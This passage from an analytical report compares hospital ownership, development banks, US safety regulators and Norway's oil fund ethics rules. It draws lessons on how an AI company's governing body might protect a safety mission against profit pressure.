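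In a 2025 study of private equity purchases of hospitals, Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared 49 purchased hospitals with 293 similar ones. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* reports seven additional deaths per 10,000 emergency visits after the purchase, a rise of 13 percent. Spending on emergency room salaries fell by 18 percent relative to the other hospitals. Financial trouble is a less plausible explanation here, because earlier work by one of the researchers found that private equity firms tend to buy financially healthier hospitals. But Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that deaths in intensive care did not change significantly, although salaries there fell too.

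The best counterexample comes from Germany, where hospitals receive fixed prices. Eren Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg (2026), in *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*, found that 30-day mortality after heart attacks fell by 1.24 percentage points, from about 12.8 percent, in the three years after a hospital changed owners. Acquired hospitals were also more likely to open a laboratory for treating blocked arteries. The study shows that new capital can save lives when the investment that attracts patients also makes them safer, but it is not evidence for the profit motive itself because it covers purchases by all kinds of owner.

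### Danish companies owned by foundations

Nonprofit foundations control enough companies in Denmark for researchers to study them as a group. Hwang and Lund cite estimates that about 1,400 of these foundations account for 5 to 10 percent of Denmark's economic activity and roughly half of its research and development. Novo Nordisk contributes a great deal of that research and development. Much of the research on foundation ownership comes from Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and co-authors including Henry Hansmann.

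Thomsen and Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well financially as investor-owned ones, contrary to standard theory. Thomsen and other co-authors found that these companies survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often, which suggests a longer time horizon. They also tend to keep employees longer and pay them better. Some of these differences may have existed before the foundations took over, because founders usually donate companies that are already successful.

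A company may survive for a century because it drops any goal that becomes expensive, so its age is not evidence that it has kept a safety goal. Paying staff well is closer to a financial sacrifice, but loyal and experienced employees may earn the company more than they cost.

Many of these foundations also have an easier task than an institution responsible for AI safety. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, funds scientific research with its dividends from the brewer. Higher beer profits mean more money for science, so its two goals rarely conflict. A foundation that must sometimes stop its company from selling a dangerous product loses dividends each time it does so.

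Hansmann and Thomsen also studied how separate the foundation's leadership is from the company's, for example whether the same people sit on both boards. Companies with more separate leadership tended to be more profitable. One explanation is that foundation directors who do not run the business can judge its managers more objectively. Another is that successful companies may adopt more formal structures as they grow.

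Separation could help a safety guardian for the same reason, since directors should find it easier to stop a product launch they did not plan. But the Danish result concerns profit, and directors who are good at demanding better returns will not necessarily demand more safety. Directors on a separate board may also know too little about the product to recognise a danger, so the board needs its own staff and access to the company's test results.

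### How strongly owners gain from profit

The nursing home study gives the best evidence that the strength of the profit motive matters, because all the homes in it were for-profit. Quality fell most at homes with more debt. But private equity combines debt with a short time horizon and large rewards for managers. The study cannot fully separate their effects, so a board trying to avoid the same harm would not know which to change first.

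Legal form seems to be a weaker predictor of safety outcomes. Joynt, Orav and Jha found no rise in deaths after nonprofit hospitals became for-profit. Public hospitals that passed to private operators did worse, even though private operators can be nonprofit. This suggests that the owners of an AI company should look beyond its nonprofit or public benefit status to its debts, the size of employees' shareholdings and how soon investors expect to sell.

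Strong incentives do not always cause harm. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* found no significant change in preventable hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and emergency visits fell by about 1 percent. Perhaps these firms earned more in ways that did not compete with good care, in which case the multitask model would predict little damage.

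### What outsiders can observe

If owners neglect what outsiders cannot easily check, for-profit care should look better on visible measures than on hidden ones. Four comparisons fit this pattern:

| | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes bought by private equity | Registered nurses' hours rose 10% | Nursing assistants' hours fell 3% |
| Hospitals that became for-profit, 1984–1995 | No clear change in deaths within 30 days | Deaths within a year rose 9 points for a time |
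| For-profit and nonprofit hospitals, heart attacks | Slightly fewer deaths in hospital at for-profits | More patients returned to hospital within 30 days at for-profits |
| For-profit and nonprofit dialysis clinics | Better results on standard clinical measures at for-profits | Fewer patients on transplant waiting lists at for-profits |

The heart attack figures come from *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, and the dialysis figures from *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities*, which found similar death rates under both kinds of owner. These two comparisons are weaker than the others because they do not follow institutions through a change of owner. In *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, patients at for-profit dialysis facilities at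 first seemed to be hospitalized about 5 percent more often, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for factors such as whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis.

Some evidence goes against the idea that visibility protects quality. Patients can judge their own experience of a hospital, and Medicare publishes the results of its patient surveys. Yet patients' experience worsened after private equity firms bought hospitals, and kept worsening each year, according to BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025). Nursing homes' public star ratings also fell after private equity firms bought them.

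A likely explanation is that visibility helps only if someone acts on what they see. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which poor ratings had little or no effect on demand for nursing homes, and Medicare pays the same daily rate whatever the quality. Homes lose access to Medicare money if they have too few registered nurses, and that is the kind of staffing that increased. The tax exemption for nonprofit hospitals may work the same way. Publishing the results of an AI model's safety tests may likewise achieve little unless a bad result costs the company money or stops the release.

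Staff may notice problems that patients and regulators miss. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71 percent of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 percent at nonprofits. A mission guardian could similarly survey a company's safety staff, although employees who own shares might be less candid about problems that would delay a product.

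This kind of harm is also unusually easy to detect in health care. About one in six of the nursing home patients died during their stay or within 90 days, but researchers needed millions of records and an ingenious method to find a rise of two percentage points in the death rate. Nobody will have comparable data on AI catastrophes, so an owner who waits for statistical proof that a company has become less safe will probably wait too long.

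## Case histories of public bodies that financed or taxed what they had to keep safe

Official inquiries sometimes show who in an institution compromised on safety and what those people knew at the time, because investigators can read internal memos and question the people who made the decisions. Averages over thousands of patients do not show this. Investigators have examined the World Bank Group, which lends to projects that may harm people living nearby, and three American agencies that had to keep an industry safe while promoting it or earning money from it. The United States later separated the two jobs at all three agencies, at least formally, so their histories also offer some evidence on whether separation works.

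### The World Bank's pressure to lend

The World Bank belongs to its member governments and exists to reduce poverty. It raises most of the money for its standard loans on capital markets and charges borrowers slightly more than it pays. In February 1992 its new president, Lewis Preston, asked a vice president, Willi Wapenhans, to examine the roughly 1,840 projects then under way. The Bank's *Getting Results* (1993) reports his finding that between 1981 and 1991 the share of current projects with major problems rose from 11 to 20 percent, and the share of newly evaluated projects with satisfactory results fell from 85 to 63 percent.

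Wapenhans put much of the blame on an "approval culture", according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank*. His memos and drafts are in the archive file of the World Bank's *Portfolio Management Task Force* (1992). He told Preston that the Bank's record was "measured in commitments and not in developmental achievements". An appraisal was meant to determine whether a project deserved a loan, but he wrote in his drafting notes that staff treated it as an "internal marketing tool".

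Preparing a loan took a little over two years on average, while carrying out the project took about seven, so staff could point to an approved loan long before anyone knew whether the project worked. The multitask model predicts neglect in this situation. Failed projects also hurt the Bank little financially, because governments guaranteed the loans and had to repay them anyway. In 1993 the Bank still had the highest possible credit rating, so its bondholders had no reason to complain.

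The goal was lasting benefit to poor people, and keeping to it would have required more staff time and less new lending. Staff spent an average of 12 weeks a year supervising each project, only four of them in the field. Doubling the field time would have taken about 7,400 more staff-weeks a year, or the work of roughly 160 people, which seems small for loans of almost $140 billion. Preston warned the board that more money for supervision could mean less for new loans. He and the executive directors, who represent the member governments, could choose between the two. In 1993 they adopted a plan that tied new loans more closely to the progress of a country's existing projects, and Preston promised to change how the Bank rewarded its staff.

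The world economy also explains part of the decline. Wapenhans's team studied 1,715 projects and found that each percentage-point rise in international interest rates cut a project's chance of success by two points. According to a December 1992 memo in the World Bank's *Portfolio Management* (1992) file, 41 percent of projects had serious problems in countries without an economic reform programme, compared with 18 percent in countries with a programme that the Bank supported. But these conditions do not fully excuse the Bank's incentives, because a bank that rewarded results would probably have lent less where projects kept failing.

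The task force also looked for direct signs of harm from the rush to approve loans before the financial year ended. Its draft note, in another file of the World Bank's *Portfolio Management Task Force* (1992), covers 1,478 completed projects. Of the projects approved in the last quarter of the year, 77 percent succeeded, compared with 72 percent of the others. Successful projects had also taken less time and staff work to prepare. Haste therefore seems to have done little damage, though good projects may be easier to prepare. The note also did not cover the more worrying pressure to lend for projects that have poor prospects from the start.

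The reforms seem to have helped. The Bank began to rate how well staff prepared and supervised projects, and the Independent Evaluation Group concluded thirty years later that lending had grown "without apparent sacrifice of quality". This judgement comes from the Bank's own evaluators, who add that it still relies mainly on ratings from its self-evaluation system. A few years after the reforms, the Environmental Defense Fund's *CSIS Study Critical Of World Bank, Other Development Banks* criticised a reorganisation for again strengthening the "culture of loan approval".

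### An IFC power plant and the limits of a complaint

A project can meet its goals and still harm people living nearby. In 1993, after protests over a dam on India's Narmada river, the World Bank created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from such people. Its private-sector arm, IFC, created the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) in 1999, which reports to IFC's board rather than its managers. In 2006, IFC adopted environmental and social standards that its clients must meet.

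In 2008, IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant that a Tata Power subsidiary was building at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat in India. The loan had a serious development purpose, since 400 million Indians had no electricity. IFC's standards also required the company to identify and limit harm to local people. In June 2011, an association of fishing families complained to the CAO about polluted water, falling catches and lost access to the shore. The families live in tents on the beach for eight or nine months a year and leave during the monsoon.

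The CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) describes IFC's response to the CAO's 2013 findings that IFC had broken its own rules in seven areas and had not adequately considered vulnerable groups before it lent. IFC and the World Bank dismissed these findings at first, according to *IFC erred in funding Tata Mundra power project* (Chakravartty, 2013). A month later IFC published an action plan. It carried out most of the plan, but the plan consisted mainly of studies. One of the few direct measures was a plan to improve the livelihoods of 24 people who fished on foot. The CAO told IFC in 2015 and again in 2017 that its response was insufficient.

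In September 2018 the company repaid the loan early, and IFC lost most of its influence over the plant. The company had made voluntary commitments that would have let IFC keep monitoring, but IFC took no further action. The CAO finished its last report in early 2019 but withheld it while a lawsuit against IFC was in progress. When it published the report in September 2025, fourteen years after the complaint, it called IFC's actions inadequate and closed the case.

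No public estimate exists of what keeping to the standards would have cost. The CAO thinks the most important remedies are a cooling system that reuses its water instead of discharging it into the sea, and work to restore the eroded coast. Both could be expensive for a plant of this size. IFC's managers could have demanded such measures while the loan was outstanding, and IFC's board could have told the managers to do so. The CAO could only investigate and publish, and for years it could not visit the site because the Indian government did not give permission until 2024.

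The coal plant that IFC financed shares the coast with a large port, another big coal plant and many factories, and the CAO attributes most of the damage to all of them together. But it thinks some effects, including serious erosion near the cooling outlet, probably come from the IFC-financed plant.

The villagers had also sued IFC in Washington in 2015, in a case their lawyers describe in EarthRights International's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al v. IFC*. IFC claimed absolute immunity, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue bodies like IFC over commercial activity in the United States. *NGOs worry as US court rules World Bank can't be sued* (Fried and Jalal, 2020) reports that a district judge still dismissed the case in 2020 because he thought the core conduct had taken place in India. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the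 case again in 2022.

No court ever decided whether IFC owed the villagers anything, but the prospect of paying damages may have done more to change IFC than the complaint and five years of critical findings. After the 2019 ruling, IFC's board ordered a major review, led by a former head of IFC, of how the institution handles environmental and social harm (Center for Global Development, 2020). *Ending absolute immunity for the International Finance Corporation* (2022), published by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, also credits the case with changing the wider debate on accountability.

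### The board overrules its watchdog in 2026

In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards merged the CAO with the Inspection Panel and the Bank's dispute resolution service (World Bank, 2026). The new body is to be independent of management and report directly to the boards. *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (Bretton Woods Project, 2026) reports that civil society groups doubted it would be independent enough and that its detailed rules did not yet exist.

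A harder test came the same month, after the CAO had investigated IFC's investments in Cambodian microfinance and concluded that IFC had violated its safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) reported that IFC rejected the findings about harm to borrowers. Dooley's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) reported that the head of the CAO then resigned, after IFC's board had sided against her office. An opinion article, TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), calls the board's decision unprecedented.

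The board may have had good reasons to doubt the findings, but the episode exposes a weakness in the CAO's design, which made it independent of the managers who made the investments but not of the board that answers for them. IFC is also reviewing the safeguards themselves, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) discusses, so the rules and the body that checks them are changing at the same time.

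### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the US Interior Department set up in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed to investigate, found that from the beginning the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

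In 2008 the MMS handled a record of about $23 billion from minerals on federal land and at sea. Its own funding stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to the Arctic research consortium ARCUS's account of the commission's findings. Inspectors were scarcest where the government earned the most. An Interior Department review in 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, and five inspectors for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast, where companies had drilled little for decades.

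The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, was responsible for keeping offshore drilling safe and the sea clean, but it also collected royalties from the companies it regulated. Stricter rules would have cost the companies money and delayed royalties by slowing drilling. The Interior Secretary could approve such rules, although the White House could hold them up and Congress set the budget. In 1991 the MMS considered requiring every company to have a systematic plan for managing safety. The industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the requirement came into force only after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. In the meantime, the department offered companies lower royalties to encourage drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, while reports prepared for the MMS repeatedly warned about blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. *Conflict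 of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) reports that the MMS also granted hundreds of exemptions from its rules and let companies draft regulations that suited them.

The dual mandate was probably not the only cause. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission traced the blowout itself to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. Congress could just as easily have underfunded an agency responsible only for safety. Some MMS inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies they inspected, which has more to do with weak ethics rules than with royalties. In *Examination of The Department of the Interior’s Oversight of Offshore Oil Drilling*, Brian told Congress that officials also moved too freely between the MMS and the industry. She supported splitting the agency, but only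 if expertise and ethics also improved.

Politicians of both parties agreed that the agency had failed. The Interior Department moved royalty collection to a separate office in October 2010, and a year later it gave leasing to one new bureau and safety to another. All three still reported to the Interior Secretary. The commission had wanted a safety agency whose head served a fixed term and had some protection from political pressure, but Congress did not create one.

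### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from the stations' hazards. The same five commissioners made decisions about both promotion and safety, and the congressional committee that oversaw them strongly favoured nuclear power.

Disclosing the danger of reactor accidents could hold the industry back. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that an accident might, at worst, kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s, researchers updated the study for the much larger reactors that companies were then planning, and the worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update and released the papers only in 1973, after critics demanded them.

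Stricter rules for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor's fuel from melting if it loses its normal cooling water, could be expensive because they could force plants to run at lower power. At hearings that began in 1972, several experts from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories said they doubted that the systems would work as promised. Critics also accused the commission of moving money from safety research to a new type of reactor. Although the commissioners had put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety in some other decisions, they tightened the cooling rules in December 1973, lowering the maximum permitted fuel temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

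Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave research, promotion and nuclear weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Two reasons were distrust of the AEC and the oil crisis, which made the government want a single agency for all energy research.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

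A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to foster civil aviation as well as regulate it. On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592, and the plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had wrongly packed the oxygen generators that started the fire.

The ValuJet plane's cargo hold had no smoke detectors or extinguishers. After a similar fire in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had urged the FAA to require them. The FAA refused because it thought the cost to airlines outweighed the benefit. The board later named this refusal one of the probable causes of the crash. Three months before the crash, some FAA staff had also suggested in a memo that ValuJet might need to be recertified from scratch, but the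 airline kept flying.

It looks like the agency put promotion ahead of safety, though the evidence is not conclusive. American regulators normally have to weigh a major rule's costs against its benefits, so an agency that cared only about safety might have reached the same conclusion.

In October 1996 Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. The FAA ordered airlines to install the fire equipment in 1998.

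### Did separation work?

Congress removed the FAA's promotional duty by changing only the wording of the law, so the agency's later record is little evidence of whether separating promotion from safety works. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, and the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Removing the duty had not made the FAA independent of the industry, but the agency had received little help to become so.

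Nuclear power is a better test, because Congress created a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with its own commissioners. In January 1975, days after it opened, the NRC ordered about twenty reactors to shut down so their owners could check for cracked pipes. This is weak evidence that separation worked, because the Atomic Energy Commission had given a very similar order four months earlier. Clearer evidence came in 1987, when the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years, at great cost to its owners.

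The NRC has also yielded to the industry's interests. Most of its first staff came from the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived and that the NRC had at times put the industry's convenience first. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to wait until mid-February. Soon afterwards, workers found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was due in large part to a wish to spare the owner money, although the NRC by then had no duty to promote nuclear power and earned nothing from the plant's sales.

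The nuclear weapons plants give a rough idea of what might have happened without the split, because the agency that ran them also went on judging their safety. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty. Cleaning up the weapons sites is expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Civilian reactors have no comparable record. The comparison favours separation, but it is far from exact, because the weapons plants were older and secret, and much of the pollution dates from before 1974.

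The offshore reform had weaker results, at least at first. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement. Although safety was now its only goal, the bureau also struggled to hire engineers because oil companies paid them much more.

Defenders of combined agencies argue that separation can make this problem worse. A body that builds or finances something knows how it works and can influence the design early, whereas a separate regulator may see only the finished application. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees partly because they understood the aircraft best. The offshore regulator relied on technical standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which, Oil Change International notes, also lobbies for drilling. The greatest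 improvement in American airline safety may also owe more to cooperation between the regulator and the industry than to separation. From 1998 the FAA and the airlines pooled their safety data, and the FAA reports that the risk of death on commercial flights fell by 83 percent in ten years. Better aircraft and training also helped, so it is hard to say how much cooperation contributed.

IFC had influence over the Mundra plant while it was a lender and lost it when the company repaid the loan. The CAO, which had no such influence, could not get the cooling system changed. But IFC's influence did the fishing families little good in the seven years between their complaint and the repayment, because the people who had it did not use it to help them.

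A separate regulator can also build its own expertise. Congress created the NRC with a research office, and the NRC now stations inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant, where they see the plant daily without working for its owner. An AI company's mission guardian could similarly have its own engineers inside the company, with access to test results before managers settle on a release date. It would have to pay them enough to compete with the company, preferably not in company shares.

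Governments can also restore the old goal. A 2024 law required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider the economic benefits of nuclear power, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters argue that excessive caution has kept the country dependent on coal and gas, which kill far more people than nuclear power does. On this view, the NRC's single goal of nuclear safety had led it to neglect a different danger to the public. If they are wrong, the government has restored much of the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress tried to end in 1974.

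## Case history: Norway's wealth fund and its technology shares

The Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, invests Norway's oil and gas income abroad. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, and its returns pay for more than a quarter of the state budget. In November 2025, Norway's parliament reopened a protective rule it had once supported, as the US Congress did with its nuclear regulator, and stopped the fund from excluding companies on ethical grounds. The finance minister had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies.

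### How the fund excluded companies

Norwegian law requires the fund's managers to seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk and, within that limit, to manage the money responsibly. Since 2004 the state has also recognised two ethical obligations. One is to preserve the oil wealth for future generations, which the fund does by earning a good return. The other is to avoid owning companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of basic ethical norms.

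The government described the Finance Ministry's guidelines in its instructions to the committee that later reviewed the rules, Regjeringen.no's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025). Some guidelines ruled out products, including tobacco, certain weapons and, above a threshold, coal. Others covered conduct, such as serious human rights violations, abuses in war, severe environmental damage and corruption.

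A Council on Ethics, independent of both the ministry and the fund's managers, investigated companies in which the fund already owned shares. If it found an unacceptable risk, it recommended that Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, exclude the company or put it under observation. The bank's executive board made the decision after considering whether the bank could achieve more by using its influence as a shareholder. The public could read both the decision and the Council's reasons. By November 2025, 180 companies were on the exclusion list, and the fund owned shares in nearly 8,500.

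The system dealt with two of the problems from the theory section. The Council had no responsibility for returns, so it could investigate a company without worrying about what a sale would cost. The ministry also removed excluded companies from the index it used to judge the bank's managers. If an excluded share doubled in price, the managers' results looked no worse, although the state still missed the gain.

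Following the rules had also cost the fund little. Norges Bank has estimated that all exclusions since 2006 reduced the return on the fund's shares by a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. When the fund excluded the American retailer Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers, the US ambassador objected publicly, but the Norwegian government did not change the system.

### From Caterpillar to the pause

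In August 2025, weeks before a general election, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund had invested in a company that maintained Israeli warplanes used in Gaza. *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026) reports that the Socialist Left Party said it would not negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had sold its shares in several companies.

On 25 August the fund announced that it had excluded five Israeli banks and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israeli forces had used to demolish homes in Gaza. The fund's Caterpillar shares were worth about $2.1 billion at the end of June, roughly 0.1% of its total value. The US State Department said it was "very concerned", according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, suggested imposing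 tariffs on Norway and refusing visas to the people who ran the fund.

Labour won the election. On 23 October its finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, told parliament that the ethical rules needed a review. On 4 November parliament asked the government to suspend the Council's recommendations and the bank's exclusions until new rules were in place. It also asked that the fund remain a broadly diversified global fund, and for a faster response when war changes the situation in a country where the fund invests.

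*Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear-weapons campaign group ICAN Norge, reports that Labour presented the proposal on the day of the vote, without the usual committee stage or a hearing. Four parties from the centre and right voted for it. The leader of the Socialist Left, whose votes the minority government often relies on, called Labour's conduct "a betrayal", according to FriFagbevegelse's *Ny rapport om Oljefondet* (2026).

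The ministry's interim rules took effect three days later. They left the criteria for unethical products and conduct unchanged (Finansdepartementet, *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2025). The Council still looks for companies that breach the criteria, but it may only inform the bank. The bank may then talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them under its ordinary investment mandate. The bank had previously used such sales for relatively small holdings and justified them as a way to reduce financial risk, so they are a poor substitute for excluding a very large company. Council member Cecilie Hellestveit resigned in response to the rules.

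The fund does not seem to have rushed back into Israel. Bjørnar Moxnes of the left-wing Red Party complained that its Israeli shares had grown twice as much as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026. But the growth came from rising share prices, and Wergeland and Lydersen note that the fund owned shares in fewer Israeli companies than in the summer of 2025.

### What $230 billion at risk means

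Stoltenberg explained the pause in an interview on 10 November, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). He said the Caterpillar sale had risked setting a "template". Caterpillar makes machines for general use, and the Council had held it responsible for what one army did with them. The same reasoning might apply to companies that sell cloud computing and software to the Israeli state, as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet do. The technology shares at risk were worth as much as $230 billion, which is 11 percent of the $2.1 trillion fund and about 110 times the value of the Caterpillar stake.

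In a forced sale, buyers would have paid the fund roughly the $230 billion its technology shares were worth. The lasting cost would be the difference between what those shares went on to earn and what the fund earned on whatever it bought instead. If the technology shares did two percentage points a year better, the fund would earn $4.6 billion a year less, or about 0.2 percent of its value. Relative to fund size, this is around twice the yearly cost of CalPERS's tobacco ban. If they did ten points better, the difference would be $23 billion a year, or 1.1 percent. If the AI boom ended badly, the fund would gain from having sold.

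In its instructions to the committee, the government also warned that excluding a few large technology companies would worsen the fund's balance between expected return and risk. Those companies now make up a large part of the world's stock markets, so a fund without them would follow those markets much less closely. This argument is sound, but it applies to any ethical rule that affects very large companies, whatever those companies have done.

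The $230 billion was also an upper limit, because the Council examined companies one at a time and Norges Bank could refuse its advice. Parliament stepped in before the Council had recommended selling any of the technology giants, so nobody knows whether the bank would have sold them. Selling would have angered Washington and risked a large loss, but refusing would also have been awkward because the public could have read the Council's reasons for selling.

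Fear of American retaliation may have mattered as much as the money. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, so retaliation could hurt it even if technology shares did badly. In February 2026 the central bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said the fund faced conflicting expectations at home and abroad about responsible investment (Reuters, *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*, 2026). The episode therefore cannot show how large a purely financial loss Norway would have accepted to keep its ethical rules.

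### The committee's proposals

The government appointed a committee of nine, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem. It delivered its 430-page report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. The business school where one of the members teaches summarised the proposals in NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). They would make part of the interim arrangement permanent, but would let the bank exclude companies again:

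| | Before November 2025 | Since November 2025 | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Ethics | Investigates and recommends exclusion or observation | Investigates and informs the bank | Assesses the risk but does not recommend a measure |
| Norges Bank | Decides on the recommendation | Engages with companies but cannot exclude them on ethical grounds | Chooses the measure, normally trying engagement first |

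The Oil Fund has good reason to try engagement first, because an investor that sells its shares loses its influence, just as the IFC lost its influence when the Mundra power company repaid its loan. But the fund owns about 1.5 percent of a typical company, which gives it little power over the management of a technology giant. Much of its influence comes from the threat of a public exclusion that other investors may copy. If a company believes that the fund cannot afford to sell, that threat disappears and engagement becomes weaker.

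The committee also wants to make the Council's advice to Norges Bank confidential (Tollersrud, 2026, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*). It is concerned that a public warning from such a large fund can seriously harm a company. The bank would still publish which companies it had excluded and why, according to NHH. However, the public might never learn that the Council had found a grave risk at a company the bank decided to keep. Outsiders would need that information to judge whether the bank puts money first.

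The third major proposal is to loosen the ban on makers of nuclear weapons. The fund could invest in such a company if it is based in an ally of Norway that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state, which in practice means the United States, Britain or France. The fund could again buy shares in Lockheed Martin, which makes Norway's fighter jets, and BAE Systems, which is to build the country's new frigates.

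The committee argued that Norway depends more than before on NATO's nuclear deterrent, and that these companies make weapons Norway needs for its own protection. Stoltenberg called the existing ban a paradox. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, replied that investing would send the world a "life-threatening" signal that nuclear weapons are acceptable.

Stoltenberg took no position on the specific proposals when he received the report. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would form a view and make a proposal after a consultation, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The Socialist Left and the Greens attacked the report, and Labour needs both parties to pass its budget. The Liberals called the nuclear proposal "enormously problematic". The Conservatives thought the report a good starting point, and the Progress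 Party welcomed the nuclear change. Labour could again win a vote with support from the right, as it did in November 2025, but that might damage its relations with its budget partners.

### Whether size now protects a company

Critics think the fund's largest holdings are now safe from exclusion. In Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*, the head of its Norwegian branch, John Peder Egenæs, warns that the proposals could make some investments too important to exclude. A company might stay in the fund even after talks about its conduct had failed. Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, told the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK that weakening the Council would invite more pressure on the authorities from political interests at home and abroad.

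The timing supports the critics. The fund applied its rules to Caterpillar, but the government suspended them when the same reasoning could have led to the sale of holdings about a hundred times larger. Stoltenberg argued that selling some of the world's largest companies would conflict with the purpose of a broad index fund, not that the technology companies had behaved better than Caterpillar.

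Some of the government's questions to the committee also pointed toward more lenient treatment of large companies. One was whether the Council should consider how much of a company's business is connected to the violation. Suppose two companies each have a $500 million contract with an army that commits war crimes. If one has $1 billion in revenue and the other has $250 billion, the contract is half of the first company's business and 0.2 percent of the second's. A test based on this share would tend to spare the larger company, although the victims suffer the same harm.

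Another question was whether to treat general-purpose products differently from those designed for a particular use. The moral case for this distinction is stronger, because a company that designs a missile knows what it is for, whereas a company that rents out computers may not know what its customers do with them. But the distinction would also help most of the fund's largest technology holdings, and it might have helped Caterpillar too.

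Egenæs goes further and says that, in practice, companies at risk of contributing to serious violations of international law would never leave the fund. That claim is too strong, because under the proposals the bank could still exclude a company if engagement failed. The fund has not yet had to make that decision about a technology giant under any rules. If it excluded one after talks failed, the critics would be wrong that such companies are shielded. If it kept one, outsiders might not know that the Council had objected.

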